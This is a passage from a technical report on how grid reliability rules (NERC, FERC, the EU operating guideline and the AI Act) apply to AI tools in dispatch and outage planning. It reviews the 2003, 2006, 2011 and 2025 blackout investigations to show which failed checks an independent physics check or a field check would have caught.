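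Operators also need a way to complete the assessment when their software fails. NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real Time Assessments*, guidance on an earlier version of TOP-001 with the same 30-minute rule, gives examples for losing the contingency-analysis program and for losing the whole energy management system, the control room's main suite of software. FERC and ERO Enterprise's *Real-time Assessments* (2021), a joint review by FERC, NERC and the regional bodies, advises operators to decide in advance when they will switch to the backup method, for example after 10 or 15 minutes, and to train and drill for it. Those times suit a program that stops working, but operators would have no reason to start counting the minutes if an AI tool kept producing plausible wrong answers. The backup plan for an AI tool therefore also needs a rule for when to stop using it while it is still running.

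### The quality of data, software and staff

TOP-010(i) and IRO-018(i) come closest to requiring evidence about a tool. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must have criteria for judging their real-time data, such as whether a reading is out of range or out of date. They must show control-room staff the quality of the data and act on problems. A similar requirement covers the quality of the analysis in their real-time assessments. NERC accepts dated logs, checklists and voice recordings as evidence that a coordinator follows its procedure. Both standards also require a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails.

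Each organisation chooses its own criteria, and the obvious ones suit conventional software, which gives visible signs of trouble such as a power flow that fails to converge or a state estimator that leaves large mismatches with the readings. A neural network returns an answer for almost any input, so a company that used one in its real-time assessments would need a different criterion. It could, for example, solve a sample of cases again each day with the full AC equations and count the violations that the network missed. NERC sets no maximum for that count. These two standards apply only to real-time work, so they do not cover an AI that produces the next-day study or the outage plan.

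AI could do some of the quality checking, for example by flagging suspect readings. But if the same program uses those readings to produce a plan, its check of them is not independent evidence that the plan is sound.

PER-003 requires organisations to staff real-time control room positions with operators who hold the right NERC certificate. Certification requires an examination and is not open to programs, so these operators must be people. The standard does not specify how many operators a desk needs or how much of the work they must do themselves. In its 2024 comments, NERC welcomed the prospect that AI tools would let less experienced operators perform senior operators' tasks. That could ease a shortage of skilled staff, but it could also leave an operator approving recommendations that only a senior colleague would know to reject. The certificate covers competence in running a grid, and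 PER-003 does not cover the ability to spot a bad AI recommendation. PER-005, a separate training standard, requires each company to train its operators for its own list of tasks, and a company could add the review of AI plans to that list.

The critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards for cyber security apply mainly to computers whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. They probably cover a program that feeds the five-minute dispatch but not one that proposes maintenance dates six months ahead, even though an intruder who corrupted the maintenance program could weaken the grid for a week.

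For the more important computers, CIP-010 requires a record of the installed software, called a baseline, and authorisation for any change to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a vendor's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing the baseline, so the utility's change process may never catch it. Even when the process catches an update, the utility only has to verify that its security controls still work, and need not compare the new model's recommendations with the old one's. TOP-001 partly addresses this by requiring transmission operators to give their control-room staff authority to approve planned maintenance of monitoring and assessment tools. A utility could treat each model update as such maintenance, and a safety case should probably require this.

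In Order No. 919, FERC (2026) approved new versions of 11 CIP standards, mainly to accommodate virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones. The new versions widen change management beyond a fixed baseline, which may help with AI tools, depending on how auditors apply the wording to a model that runs on a vendor's servers. They become mandatory on July 1, 2028, the start of the first quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order took effect on May 26, 2026, but companies may adopt them earlier.

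The new versions also contain an exception for systems that cannot support a required security control, such as NERC's example of a "black box" device with few settings. A company using the exception chooses its own equally effective alternative. FERC worried that regulators would lose sight of these choices, so it ordered NERC to write criteria, submit an annual summary, and make companies report each use of the exception. FERC did not require advance approval, so if a utility bought a sealed AI appliance and used the exception, the regulator could learn of it only afterwards.

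### The European operating rules

The EU's system operation guideline, Regulation 2017/1485, binds transmission system operators directly and requires them to run contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes, twice as often as the North American minimum. Each operator keeps a list of contingencies in its own network and in the parts of neighbouring networks that affect it. The list always includes the loss of a single line or generator (an "ordinary contingency"). It includes the loss of several elements from a common cause, such as the collapse of a tower that carries two circuits (an "exceptional contingency"), if that loss is likely or damaging enough. Operators leave out simultaneous failures with no common cause.

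The grid must remain within its limits after any contingency on the list, but the guideline allows exceptions. An operator need not meet the N-1 criterion during a switching sequence, or in the time it takes to prepare and carry out a remedial action. Unless national rules differ, it is also exempt when the consequences would remain local to its own area. An AI program that treated N-1 security as absolute would therefore reject lawful plans. Past operating records also include many moments when the grid was not N-1 secure, so a program trained on them could learn to propose such states when no exception applies.

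Owners of equipment that matters across borders submit their outage plans for the following year before August 1. Transmission system operators exchange preliminary plans before November 1 and settle them before December 1. A combination of outages counts as incompatible if it would break a security limit under the best forecast of grid conditions, even after the operator had used every remedial action that costs nothing. This test is more exact than anything in IRO-017, which leaves the method to the coordinator. An AI could search thousands of combinations of dates for one that passes. Its result would be only as reliable as the forecast and the list of remedial actions, and the transmission system operator would remain responsible for the plan.

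### Rules written for AI

The EU AI Act regulates the tool itself. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The developer must then manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The utility that uses the system must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. A utility that builds a system for its own use also takes on the developer's duties. These obligations were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved the date to December 2, 2027.

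Lawyers can dispute whether a dispatch program is a safety component. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a bad dispatch plan can endanger both. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure and aren't necessary for it to function. A grid can't function without dispatch, so a program that proposes the dispatch plan might not fit that description. An AI that screens the plan for dangerous contingencies would. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exemption might cover a program that extracts dates from outage requests.

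The evidence is limited even for a system that clearly qualifies. The developer of a grid safety component assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure for missed overloads or voltage violations. A system already in use before the application date is exempt from most of the obligations until someone significantly changes its design, which gives utilities a reason to install early.

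American rules aimed at AI mostly require utilities to disclose how they use it. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). Utilities must explain how they use AI and whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) describes the exercise as an audit of gas, water and electric utilities.

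An inventory of this kind gives the commission a list of places to look, but a utility can complete it accurately without testing whether any of its models are right. The reports will probably cover inspections and local outages more than dispatch, because a separate grid operator runs New York's dispatch under FERC's oversight. Arizona is at an earlier stage. In March 2026, a commissioner there opened a docket to explore the use of AI in the daily running of power plants, water plants and distribution systems (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry*, 2026).

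Federal bodies have offered advice but no binding rule on AI in grid operations. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its counterparts in several countries published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The principles advise operators to keep people in charge and make sure equipment can fail safely if the AI goes wrong. NERC's 2024 comments were mostly about benefits. They listed unit commitment, economic dispatch, maintenance scheduling and power flow among the possible uses of AI. According to a footnote, the list drew on a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated information. NERC called its view preliminary, and the list is not evidence that AI does any of these tasks safely. In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It covers governance,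 risk and staff competence, but does not change companies' existing licence duties.

### Whether rules about outcomes are enough

A utility can argue that it needs no new rules because the existing ones govern results. The transmission operator must keep the grid within its limits whether it uses a spreadsheet, a conventional solver or a neural network, and it pays the penalty if it fails. This approach has let the standards stay in use through several generations of software. Rules about particular technologies are also slow to take effect. NERC submitted its virtualisation standards to FERC in July 2024, and they will not become mandatory until 2028. A standard written for the AI models of 2024 would be badly out of date by then.

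The weakness of this argument is that a bad plan rarely produces a bad outcome. Suppose a line fails unexpectedly once every two years on average, and an AI's plans leave the grid unable to withstand that failure 1% of the time. If the two are unrelated, they will coincide about once in 200 years. A utility with 100 such lines would expect one coincidence every two years and have a 60% chance of none in the first year, so the regulator could learn almost nothing about the AI from a year without one.

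NERC's standards require a transmission operator to deal with violations that its studies predict as well as those that have already occurred. But under TOP-001 the duty to act begins only when monitoring or an assessment identifies the problem. In the earlier example of three parallel lines, a transfer of 1,000 megawatts overloads nothing until line A fails, so before then the operator can learn of the danger only from the contingency study. If an AI performs that study and misses the overload, the operator has no duty to act, and the log shows an assessment completed on time. The evidence of compliance then comes from the same tool whose reliability is in question. Auditors could miss the error too. NERC has suggested that AI might one day review routine compliance evidence, with NERC staff looking at the cases that the AI flags.

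The rules do require some evidence about tools. TOP-010(i) and IRO-018(i) require criteria for the quality of real-time analysis, and MOD-033 requires planners to compare their network models with the grid's actual behaviour at least every two years. The same idea could extend to AI. But no North American standard requires measuring, before an AI goes into service, how often it misses a violation, or requires the second study of a plan to use a separately maintained network model.

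Reliability coordinators could supply much of this without waiting for a new standard. They write the outage process, including the method for evaluating outages, and IRO-017 requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to perform the functions that process assigns them. A coordinator could require a separate AC power flow for every outage an AI proposes, using a network model that the AI's supplier does not maintain, and a running count of the violations the AI missed. The three-year record would then contain evidence about the tool as well as proof that everyone met the deadlines.

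## What blackout investigations found about failed checks

A failed check can leave a grid in danger while its operators see nothing wrong. Official investigations of four large power failures describe how this has happened without any AI. The failed checks fall into four kinds. Bad data means that a calculation uses wrong information about the grid, such as a model that shows a line in service when it is out. An omitted network means that the model leaves out lines that matter. An unrun study is a calculation that staff could have done but did not, or whose results nobody read. Unverified equipment behaviour is an assumption about a relay, a generator or the clearance under a line that nobody confirmed on the equipment itself.

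None of the investigators examined AI advisers. They established what happened and sometimes simulated what would have happened if operators had acted differently. Claims about whether a physics check would have stopped a mistake, or whether an AI adviser would have repeated it, are inferences from those findings.

### Ohio, August 2003

The August 14, 2003 blackout affected an area with an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). It began on the network of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which ran its own state estimator and contingency analysis.

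MISO's trouble started first, at about 12:15 p.m., when its state estimator produced a result that disagreed badly with the readings. A 230-kilovolt line was out of service, but its model still showed the line in service. An analyst corrected the line's status and had good results by 1:07. While working on the problem, the analyst had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

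MISO's staff noticed at about 2:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had touched a tree and disconnected at 2:02, and MISO's model did not receive its status because it was in the area of a neighbouring coordinator, PJM. At 3:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to solve a model that included it. A phone call to PJM then established that the line was out. MISO's contingency analysis ran at 3:41, and both programs were back in automatic operation at 4:04, two minutes before the cascade.

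FirstEnergy's control room received its last valid alarm at 2:14. The alarm program had stalled, and nothing in the system warned the operators. At 2:41 the server hosting the program failed. The software moved to a backup server but remained stalled, and the backup failed at 2:54. Computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08 and saw normal diagnostics, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked. They learned at 3:42 that the alarms were not working. The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to FirstEnergy's neighbours.

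Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing its main 345-kilovolt lines.

| Time | Line | Loading at disconnection | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05 p.m. | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% of emergency rating | Tree contact |
| 3:32 p.m. | Hanna–Juniper | 88% of emergency rating | Tree contact |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star–South Canton | 93% of emergency rating | Tree contact |
| 4:06 p.m. | Sammis–Star | Above 120% of rating | Relay reacted to heavy current and low voltage as if to a short circuit |

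FirstEnergy's operators did not know about any of the first three line outages until about 3:45. One of those lines, Star–South Canton, had disconnected and reconnected at 2:27, and the neighbouring utility American Electric Power (AEP) had phoned about it five minutes later. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for the event and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 3:19 to say its own relay had confirmed the event, but the operators again said they had no alarm, and AEP began to treat its relay data as a fluke.

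The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that just before 3:05 the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 contingencies. Once the Harding–Chamberlin line was out, losing the Hanna–Juniper line would have pushed another line past its emergency limit. The voluntary rules of the time gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct this. FirstEnergy did not use its contingency analysis, which staff ran by hand because the automatic version had been causing problems since 1995. According to the investigators' simulations, cutting off 500 to 1,000 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. Just before 4:06, operators would have had to cut off 1,500 megawatts. After Sammis–Star disconnected, nobody could have stopped the cascade, and by 4:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down.

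A contingency analysis using FirstEnergy's own measurements would probably have given a warning soon after 3:05, 27 minutes before the next line failed, although investigators could not establish whether the line statuses in FirstEnergy's model were up to date. Existing software could run this analysis in minutes, so a faster program would have added little. At MISO, the same check would have failed because its model was wrong about which lines were in service. MISO's simpler flow monitor kept running, but it still treated the Harding–Chamberlin line as in service and so predicted no overload from losing Hanna–Juniper.

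An AI adviser that relied on the alarm system would have received no sign of trouble. One that used the raw measurements could have detected the open breakers, and perhaps also that no alarm had arrived for an hour on a hot day. At MISO, replacing the conventional estimator with an AI might have made things worse. The estimator's failure to solve led engineers to look for the missing line, whereas a neural network could have returned a plausible answer for the wrong grid configuration.

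A tree caused the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line at less than half its rating, which no power flow study could have predicted. Only a field check could have found the tree. FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year, and its notes from spring 2003 recorded fewer problems than in earlier years. The investigators concluded that observers in the air cannot reliably judge the distance between a tree and a line, and that utilities need ground patrols as well. An AI that ranked tree-trimming work from the flight notes would also have underestimated the danger from trees.

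The organisations also disagreed about the rating of the Sammis–Star line. FirstEnergy used an emergency limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. At a flow of 1,200, FirstEnergy would have found the line within its limit, and the others would have found it 12% over. Comparing the results would have exposed the disagreement, though not which rating was right.

### North-west Germany, November 2006

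More than 15 million European households lost power on the night of November 4, 2006, after a planned outage on a German line, according to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission system operators.

A shipyard asked the grid operator E.ON Netz to switch off the Conneforde–Diele line, a pair of 380-kilovolt circuits, at 1 a.m. on November 5 so that a cruise ship could move down the river Ems. E.ON Netz had agreed to such requests several times before. It studied the outage, found no N-1 violation, and told the neighbouring operators, RWE TSO in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, about the plan. Both ran their own studies. E.ON Netz and TenneT also agreed to reduce the transfer capacity between their networks by 350 megawatts during the planned outage.

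At about noon on November 3, the shipyard asked to bring the outage forward by three hours, to 10 p.m. on November 4. E.ON Netz ran another analysis, found no violation and provisionally agreed, but did not tell RWE or TenneT until 7 p.m. on November 4. The request had come too late for market rules to allow the same reduction in transfers. The forecast files that E.ON Netz sent to other operators on November 3 did not include the outage.

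At 9:29 p.m. on November 4, E.ON Netz calculated the flows on its network with a two-circuit line still in service and found no limit exceeded. Its staff then assumed, "without numerical computation", that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion with the line out. RWE did run an N-1 calculation with the line out, but only for its own network, which it found heavily loaded but secure. E.ON Netz opened the two circuits at 9:38 and 9:39, and the flow on a line between its Landesbergen substation and RWE's Wehrendorf substation rose by more than 600 megawatts.

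The relay at the Landesbergen end of that line was set to disconnect it at 3,000 amperes, and the relay at the Wehrendorf end at 2,100. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know the Wehrendorf setting. RWE said it had supplied the figure, last updated in September 2003, and had given it again by phone that evening.

Shortly after 10:05 the current passed RWE's warning level of 1,795 amperes, and at 10:08 RWE asked for urgent action. E.ON Netz's dispatchers decided to connect two busbars (conductors that each join several lines inside a substation) at Landesbergen. They expected this to lower the current by about 80 amperes but did not calculate the effect. UCTE's later simulations showed that it raised the current by 67 amperes. The relay at Wehrendorf disconnected the line two seconds after the switching, and 15 seconds later the European grid had split into three.

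The western part was suddenly short of about 9,000 megawatts, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. About 10,900 megawatts of generation also disconnected, much of it small wind and combined heat-and-power plants. Automatic relays and operators cut off customers using about 17,000 megawatts to restore the balance. Operators rejoined the three parts after 38 minutes.

A physics check on the same data would probably have caught the errors in both of E.ON Netz's untested decisions. UCTE found that part of the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion once the line was out. When it simulated the busbar switching, it got the opposite result from the one the dispatchers had estimated. UCTE recommended regular online contingency analysis and numerical tests of remedial actions.

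The relay settings are harder to check. E.ON Netz accepted up to 2,550 amperes on the Landesbergen line for an hour, so a power flow calculation using that limit could have passed a current at which the Wehrendorf relay would already have acted. The calculation takes such limits as inputs and cannot correct them. Someone had to compare the settings at the two ends of the line, either by reading them from the relays or by keeping a shared record up to date.

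An AI adviser trained on past switching could have made the same mistake about the busbars as the dispatchers, who relied on experience. Several lines were out for maintenance that weekend, and construction work at another substation, Borken, had blocked the usual east–west path through it, so patterns learned from the normal network might not have applied.

Faster analysis could have helped more here than in the other three events. The dispatchers had about two minutes between RWE's call and the switching. That was too short to change the output of power plants, but a fast program could have tested many switching options and confirmed the best few with the full AC equations. If its model had the true relay setting, the program should have rejected the busbar connection, but it is unknown whether it would have found a better option.

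### Arizona and southern California, September 2011

On September 8, 2011, a technician at the North Gila substation in Arizona was isolating a capacitor bank on a 500-kilovolt line. The technician accidentally skipped steps in the written switching order, including one that would have diverted current around the bank. When the technician began to open a disconnect switch that was still carrying current, an arc formed, and relays disconnected the line at about 3:27 p.m. *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout* (Mirheydar, 2012) also traces the start of the event to maintenance work.

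The line, which carried power from Arizona towards San Diego, had disconnected several times before, most recently on July 7, without wider consequences. This time its power moved onto lower-voltage lines to the north, including the 92-kilovolt network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a local utility. Two of the district's transformers at Coachella Valley overloaded and disconnected within 40 seconds. More equipment disconnected, until a single group of 230-kilovolt lines carried all the power flowing into the San Diego area. An automatic scheme then cut San Diego off from the network around Los Angeles, and the whole San Diego area lost power.

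The event lasted 11 minutes and left about 2.7 million customers without power, according to FERC and NERC (2012). A customer is usually one meter, and KESQ's *Feds cite poor planning for 2011 blackout* (2012) puts the number of people affected at 7 million. The losses came to about 7,800 megawatts, including 4,293 in San Diego and 2,150 in Baja California, Mexico. San Diego's utility needed 12 hours to restore power to all its customers.

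FERC and NERC concluded that the grid was not N-1 secure before the 500-kilovolt line failed. Some utilities' next-day studies did not adequately represent their neighbours' generation, demand and line outages, or contingencies outside their own borders. They also neglected equipment below 100 kilovolts, although the district's 92-kilovolt network ran in parallel with the main lines and earlier studies had shown that it mattered. As a result, the studies did not accurately predict the effects of losing the 500-kilovolt line or the transformers. With better predictions, operators could have started more generation near San Diego beforehand.

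The inquiry also criticised the relay settings at Coachella Valley. The transformers had an emergency rating of 110% of normal, and their relays disconnected them at 127%, which gave operators almost no time to relieve an overload. Planners had not studied how such protection would act in plausible contingencies, so the operating limits on the 500-kilovolt line and the lines into San Diego were invalid that day.

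The Imperial Irrigation District's operator was not watching the display of its real-time contingency analysis, which had shown that the loss of one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other. FERC and NERC also found that some organisations' tools could not alert operators to dangerous contingencies. The regional reliability coordinator issued no directives during the 11 minutes.

Repeating the next-day studies in different software would not have helped, because the new software would have left out the same network. A physics check needed a wider model that included the 92-kilovolt lines, the neighbours' plans and the relay settings. The district's calculation had already worked, but nobody had read the result. An alarm tied to the calculation could have prompted action before the line failed. Once the line was out, 40 seconds was too short for any analysis that relied on a person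 to make a decision.

An AI adviser trained on the utilities' studies would also have missed the connection between the 500-kilovolt line and the Coachella Valley transformers, since nothing in its training would have shown it. Operating history could have increased its confidence that losing the line was safe, because the same line had failed in July without harm. But the July failure is weak evidence of safety on a hot afternoon when generation in San Diego and Baja California was 1,606 megawatts below its summer peak.

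A field check was better suited than software to catching the switching error. Software could have compared the technician's next step with the written order, but it would have needed a reliable report of which steps were complete. Looking at the bypass switch before opening the disconnect would have shown directly whether the switch was in the right position.

Reconnecting the line was also difficult. When a line goes out, the difference between the phase angles at its ends grows, and closing the line while that difference is large can damage generators. FERC and NERC found that operators lacked good tools and instructions for handling this. The line's owner took two hours to restore it. An AI that proposed to withstand the loss by quickly reconnecting the line would have been wrong. An ordinary power flow on a complete model could have shown this by calculating the angle difference.

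### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E), which succeeded UCTE, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout on the European grid in more than 20 years. It was also the first there caused by overvoltage.

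ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) dates the first significant voltage swings to 10:30 that morning. The grid also began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations with agreed measures that reduced the flow on lines. The lighter loading raised the voltage, but it was still within the permitted range.

Spain's operator controlled high voltage partly with shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had disconnected some of them when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Switching the reactors by hand took time, and only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, before the generators began to disconnect.

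| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are out |

Each lost generator had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused more generators to disconnect. Automatic schemes cut off customers, as they should when frequency falls, but this could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage, because removing demand reduces the load on the lines and tends to raise the voltage.

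The panel found no single cause. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, which left little room before generators disconnected. Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts. Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their active power whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbs 60 megavars while producing 300 megawatts would absorb only 20 megavars if its output dropped to 100 megawatts, even if the voltage was already too high.

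Conventional generators were supposed to adjust their reactive power to a reference at least 75% of the time. The rule did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and some plants fell short, which carried no financial consequence. Many generators' protection settings also departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. The panel summed this up as a "perfect storm" (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026).

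The panel recommended changes to voltage control, oscillation damping, protection settings, emergency schemes and restoration. It said the necessary solutions were already technically feasible. These solutions may also be useful elsewhere, since Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that a separate ENTSO-E panel had blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia.

An AC power flow on the operator's data would have shown high voltages, which operators could already see. It would have missed the cascade if it assumed that generators would absorb reactive power and stay connected as the rules intended. A time-domain simulation has the same weakness if engineers use the required settings instead of the actual ones. The screening method in *The Iberian Blackout*, which predicts follow-on disconnections, requires the voltage at which each plant will actually disconnect. Engineers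 can establish that only with a field check, in which they read the protection settings and test how the plant responds to a change in voltage.

Operating records could have exposed part of the problem sooner. An AI or a spreadsheet could have compared each generator's reactive power with its reference every day, which would have identified the plants that fell short.

An AI dispatch adviser trained on simulations in which generators perform as expected would have made the same error, and it might have added to the danger. The panel found that rapid changes in the output of fixed-power-factor plants caused rapid changes in voltage. An adviser that cut solar output sharply to save money would therefore have raised the voltage, and one built on the DC approximation could not have predicted the increase.

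Faster analysis might have helped operators in the two hours after 10:30, for example by warning that the measures against oscillations would leave too few reactors in service, but it could not have helped in the last 24 seconds. Automatic switching of the reactors would probably have helped more than faster analysis.

The evidence from Spain is also incomplete. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that owners of some plants had no fault recordings, so it could not determine why those plants disconnected. Some clocks were too inaccurate to establish the order of events. An AI trained on these records would lack the same information.

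### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the main failures by kind. The last three columns are inferences.

| Failure | Kind | Would a physics check on the same data catch it? | Is a field check needed? | Would an AI adviser repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003: FirstEnergy did not use its contingency analysis | Unrun study | Probably | No | Not if it read raw measurements and ran the study itself |
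| 2003: MISO's model had wrong line statuses | Bad data | No | Breaker positions, confirmed by the owner | Yes |
| 2003: trees stood too close to lines | Unverified equipment behaviour | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2006: E.ON Netz did not calculate the effects of switching | Unrun study | Probably | No | Possibly, if it relied on past patterns |
| 2006: dispatchers did not know a relay's setting | Bad data | No | Reading the relay, or a reliable record | Yes |
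| 2011: studies left out neighbouring and low-voltage lines | Omitted network | No | No, a wider model | Yes |
| 2011: an operator did not watch the contingency results | Unrun study | It already had | No | Not if it raised an alarm |
| 2011: a technician skipped switching steps | Unverified equipment behaviour | No | Yes | Yes, if it trusted the log |
| 2025: generators did not control voltage or stay connected as assumed | Unverified equipment behaviour | No | Yes | Yes |

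An automatic check that solved the network equations again on the same data would have addressed the studies that weren't run, but little else. Such a check is still useful because it doesn't depend on someone remembering to run it, and the missing studies in Ohio and Germany were among the most damaging omissions in the four events. But automation can stop without anyone noticing, as FirstEnergy's alarms did, so an automatic check needs a separate monitor to confirm that it is still running and producing sensible results.

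To catch the other failures, a check must use information that the original plan did not. After about 50 minutes of failed attempts with the software, MISO corrected its model by calling the neighbouring coordinator. The same applies to slower maintenance decisions, such as those before the 2025 fire at the North Hyde substation in London.

These cases may understate the value of fast analysis, which is useful mainly before an emergency. A program that can run thousands of studies overnight could repeat each one with a relay set too low, a generator that does not respond to voltage, or a neighbour's line out of service. This could show which assumptions the plan depended on, so that the utility's technicians could check those first, but it would not show which assumptions were false. In 2011, such a program would still have needed the 92-kilovolt network in its model.

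The four investigations also do not show how often checks fail, because investigators study blackouts and write no official report when a check catches an error during normal operation. A utility that wants a failure rate for its own checks has to count the smaller events itself, including the hours when its state estimator did not solve, the line statuses that turned out to be wrong, and the generators that failed a test.

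## How AI produces dispatch plans and how wrong they can be

The harm an AI can do through a dispatch plan depends largely on how much conventional calculation follows the AI's output. An AI forecast goes through an optimiser that enforces the network's limits. If a surrogate model replaces that optimiser, the physics check is the only calculation left between the AI and the generators.

### The dispatch problem

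Economic dispatch looks for the cheapest output *p*ᵢ for each running generator *i*. The security-constrained version also keeps every line within its limits before and after each contingency. Under the DC approximation, the problem is to minimise

Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ)

subject to

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ = *D*

*a*ᵢ ≤ *p*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ for every generator *i*

|*f*ₖ| ≤ *R*ₖ for every line *k*

|*f*ₖ + LODFₖ,ℓ *f*ℓ| ≤ *R*′ₖ for every line *k* after the loss of any other line *ℓ*

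Here *c*ᵢ is the generator's cost, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are its lowest and highest outputs, and *D* is total demand. The flow on line *k* is *f*ₖ, its normal rating is *R*ₖ and its post-contingency rating is *R*′ₖ. Planning for the loss of a generator adds similar constraints, which must also specify which other generators make up the shortfall. A grid with 10,000 lines has about 100 million post-contingency line limits, but usually only a few affect the answer.

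AC optimal power flow replaces the DC flows with the full AC equations and adds limits on voltage and reactive power. It is harder to solve, and a solver may stop at a plan that no small change would improve even though a cheaper plan exists.

Unit commitment adds the on/off decisions. For each generator *i* and hour *t*, *u*ᵢₜ is 1 if the generator runs and 0 if it doesn't, and

*u*ᵢₜ *a*ᵢ ≤ *p*ᵢₜ ≤ *u*ᵢₜ *b*ᵢ

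Σᵢ (*u*ᵢₜ *b*ᵢ − *p*ᵢₜ) ≥ *S*ₜ

The second line requires the running generators to have at least *S*ₜ megawatts of unused capacity, called reserve. Real formulations also include start-up costs, minimum running times and limits on how quickly output can change. With 100 generators and 24 hours, there are 2²⁴⁰⁰ on/off combinations. Solvers rule out most of them without trying each one, and normally stop once they can prove that the plan costs at most a small percentage more than the cheapest.

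### Forecasts that feed the optimiser

Short-term demand forecasting with neural networks was one of the earliest uses of machine learning in power systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*. The model predicts demand for each hour from weather forecasts, the calendar and past demand. Similar models predict wind and solar output. The optimiser assumes these predictions are correct, so a forecast error can reach the grid through a plan that satisfies every constraint.

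Suppose an operator is planning for 6 p.m. tomorrow. The largest generator will be running at its full output of 900 megawatts, so the operator wants at least 900 megawatts of reserve on the other generators.

| Megawatts at 6 p.m. | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 10,000 | 10,300 |
| Solar output | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Needed from other generators | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| Capacity of the other generators running | 9,000 | 9,000 |
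| Reserve | 1,000 | 500 |

Demand was 3% above the forecast and solar output 10% below it, and these errors halved the reserve. If the largest generator now fails, the system will be 400 megawatts short. Fast-starting gas turbines may cover some of that, but steam plants start too slowly. If imports can't cover the rest, operators will have to cut off customers. The plan would have passed a physics check that used the same forecast, so the forecast is a source of common-cause failure.

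Forecasters usually report average errors, but a grid operator's reserve has to cover rare large ones. Errors in demand and solar forecasts can also have the same cause. Unexpected cloud reduces the output of solar farms and raises demand on the grid where many homes have rooftop panels. If an operator holds less reserve because the average error has fallen, the next large error could do more harm.

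Forecasting models also become outdated. Pandemic restrictions cut weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020 at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, according to *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024). A model trained on earlier years would have predicted too much demand, which leaves plenty of reserve but wastes money on unneeded plants. Walter and colleagues note that a gradual decline in a model's accuracy is harder to deal with, because staff can't easily tell when to retrain the model or switch to a backup.

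### Starting points and dropped constraints

A model can predict the generators' outputs and voltages from the network, demand and costs. A solver can then use the prediction as its starting point, called a warm start, and usually needs fewer steps if the prediction is near the answer. The solver corrects the prediction and still enforces every constraint.

*GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a graph neural network with 15 million parameters, trained on 54 grids of 500 to 4,000 buses. The network is meant to speed up solvers that slow down when the grid is under strain. On a Texas test grid of about 2,000 buses, a standard solver took 24 seconds at normal demand and 83 seconds when demand rose by less than 10%.

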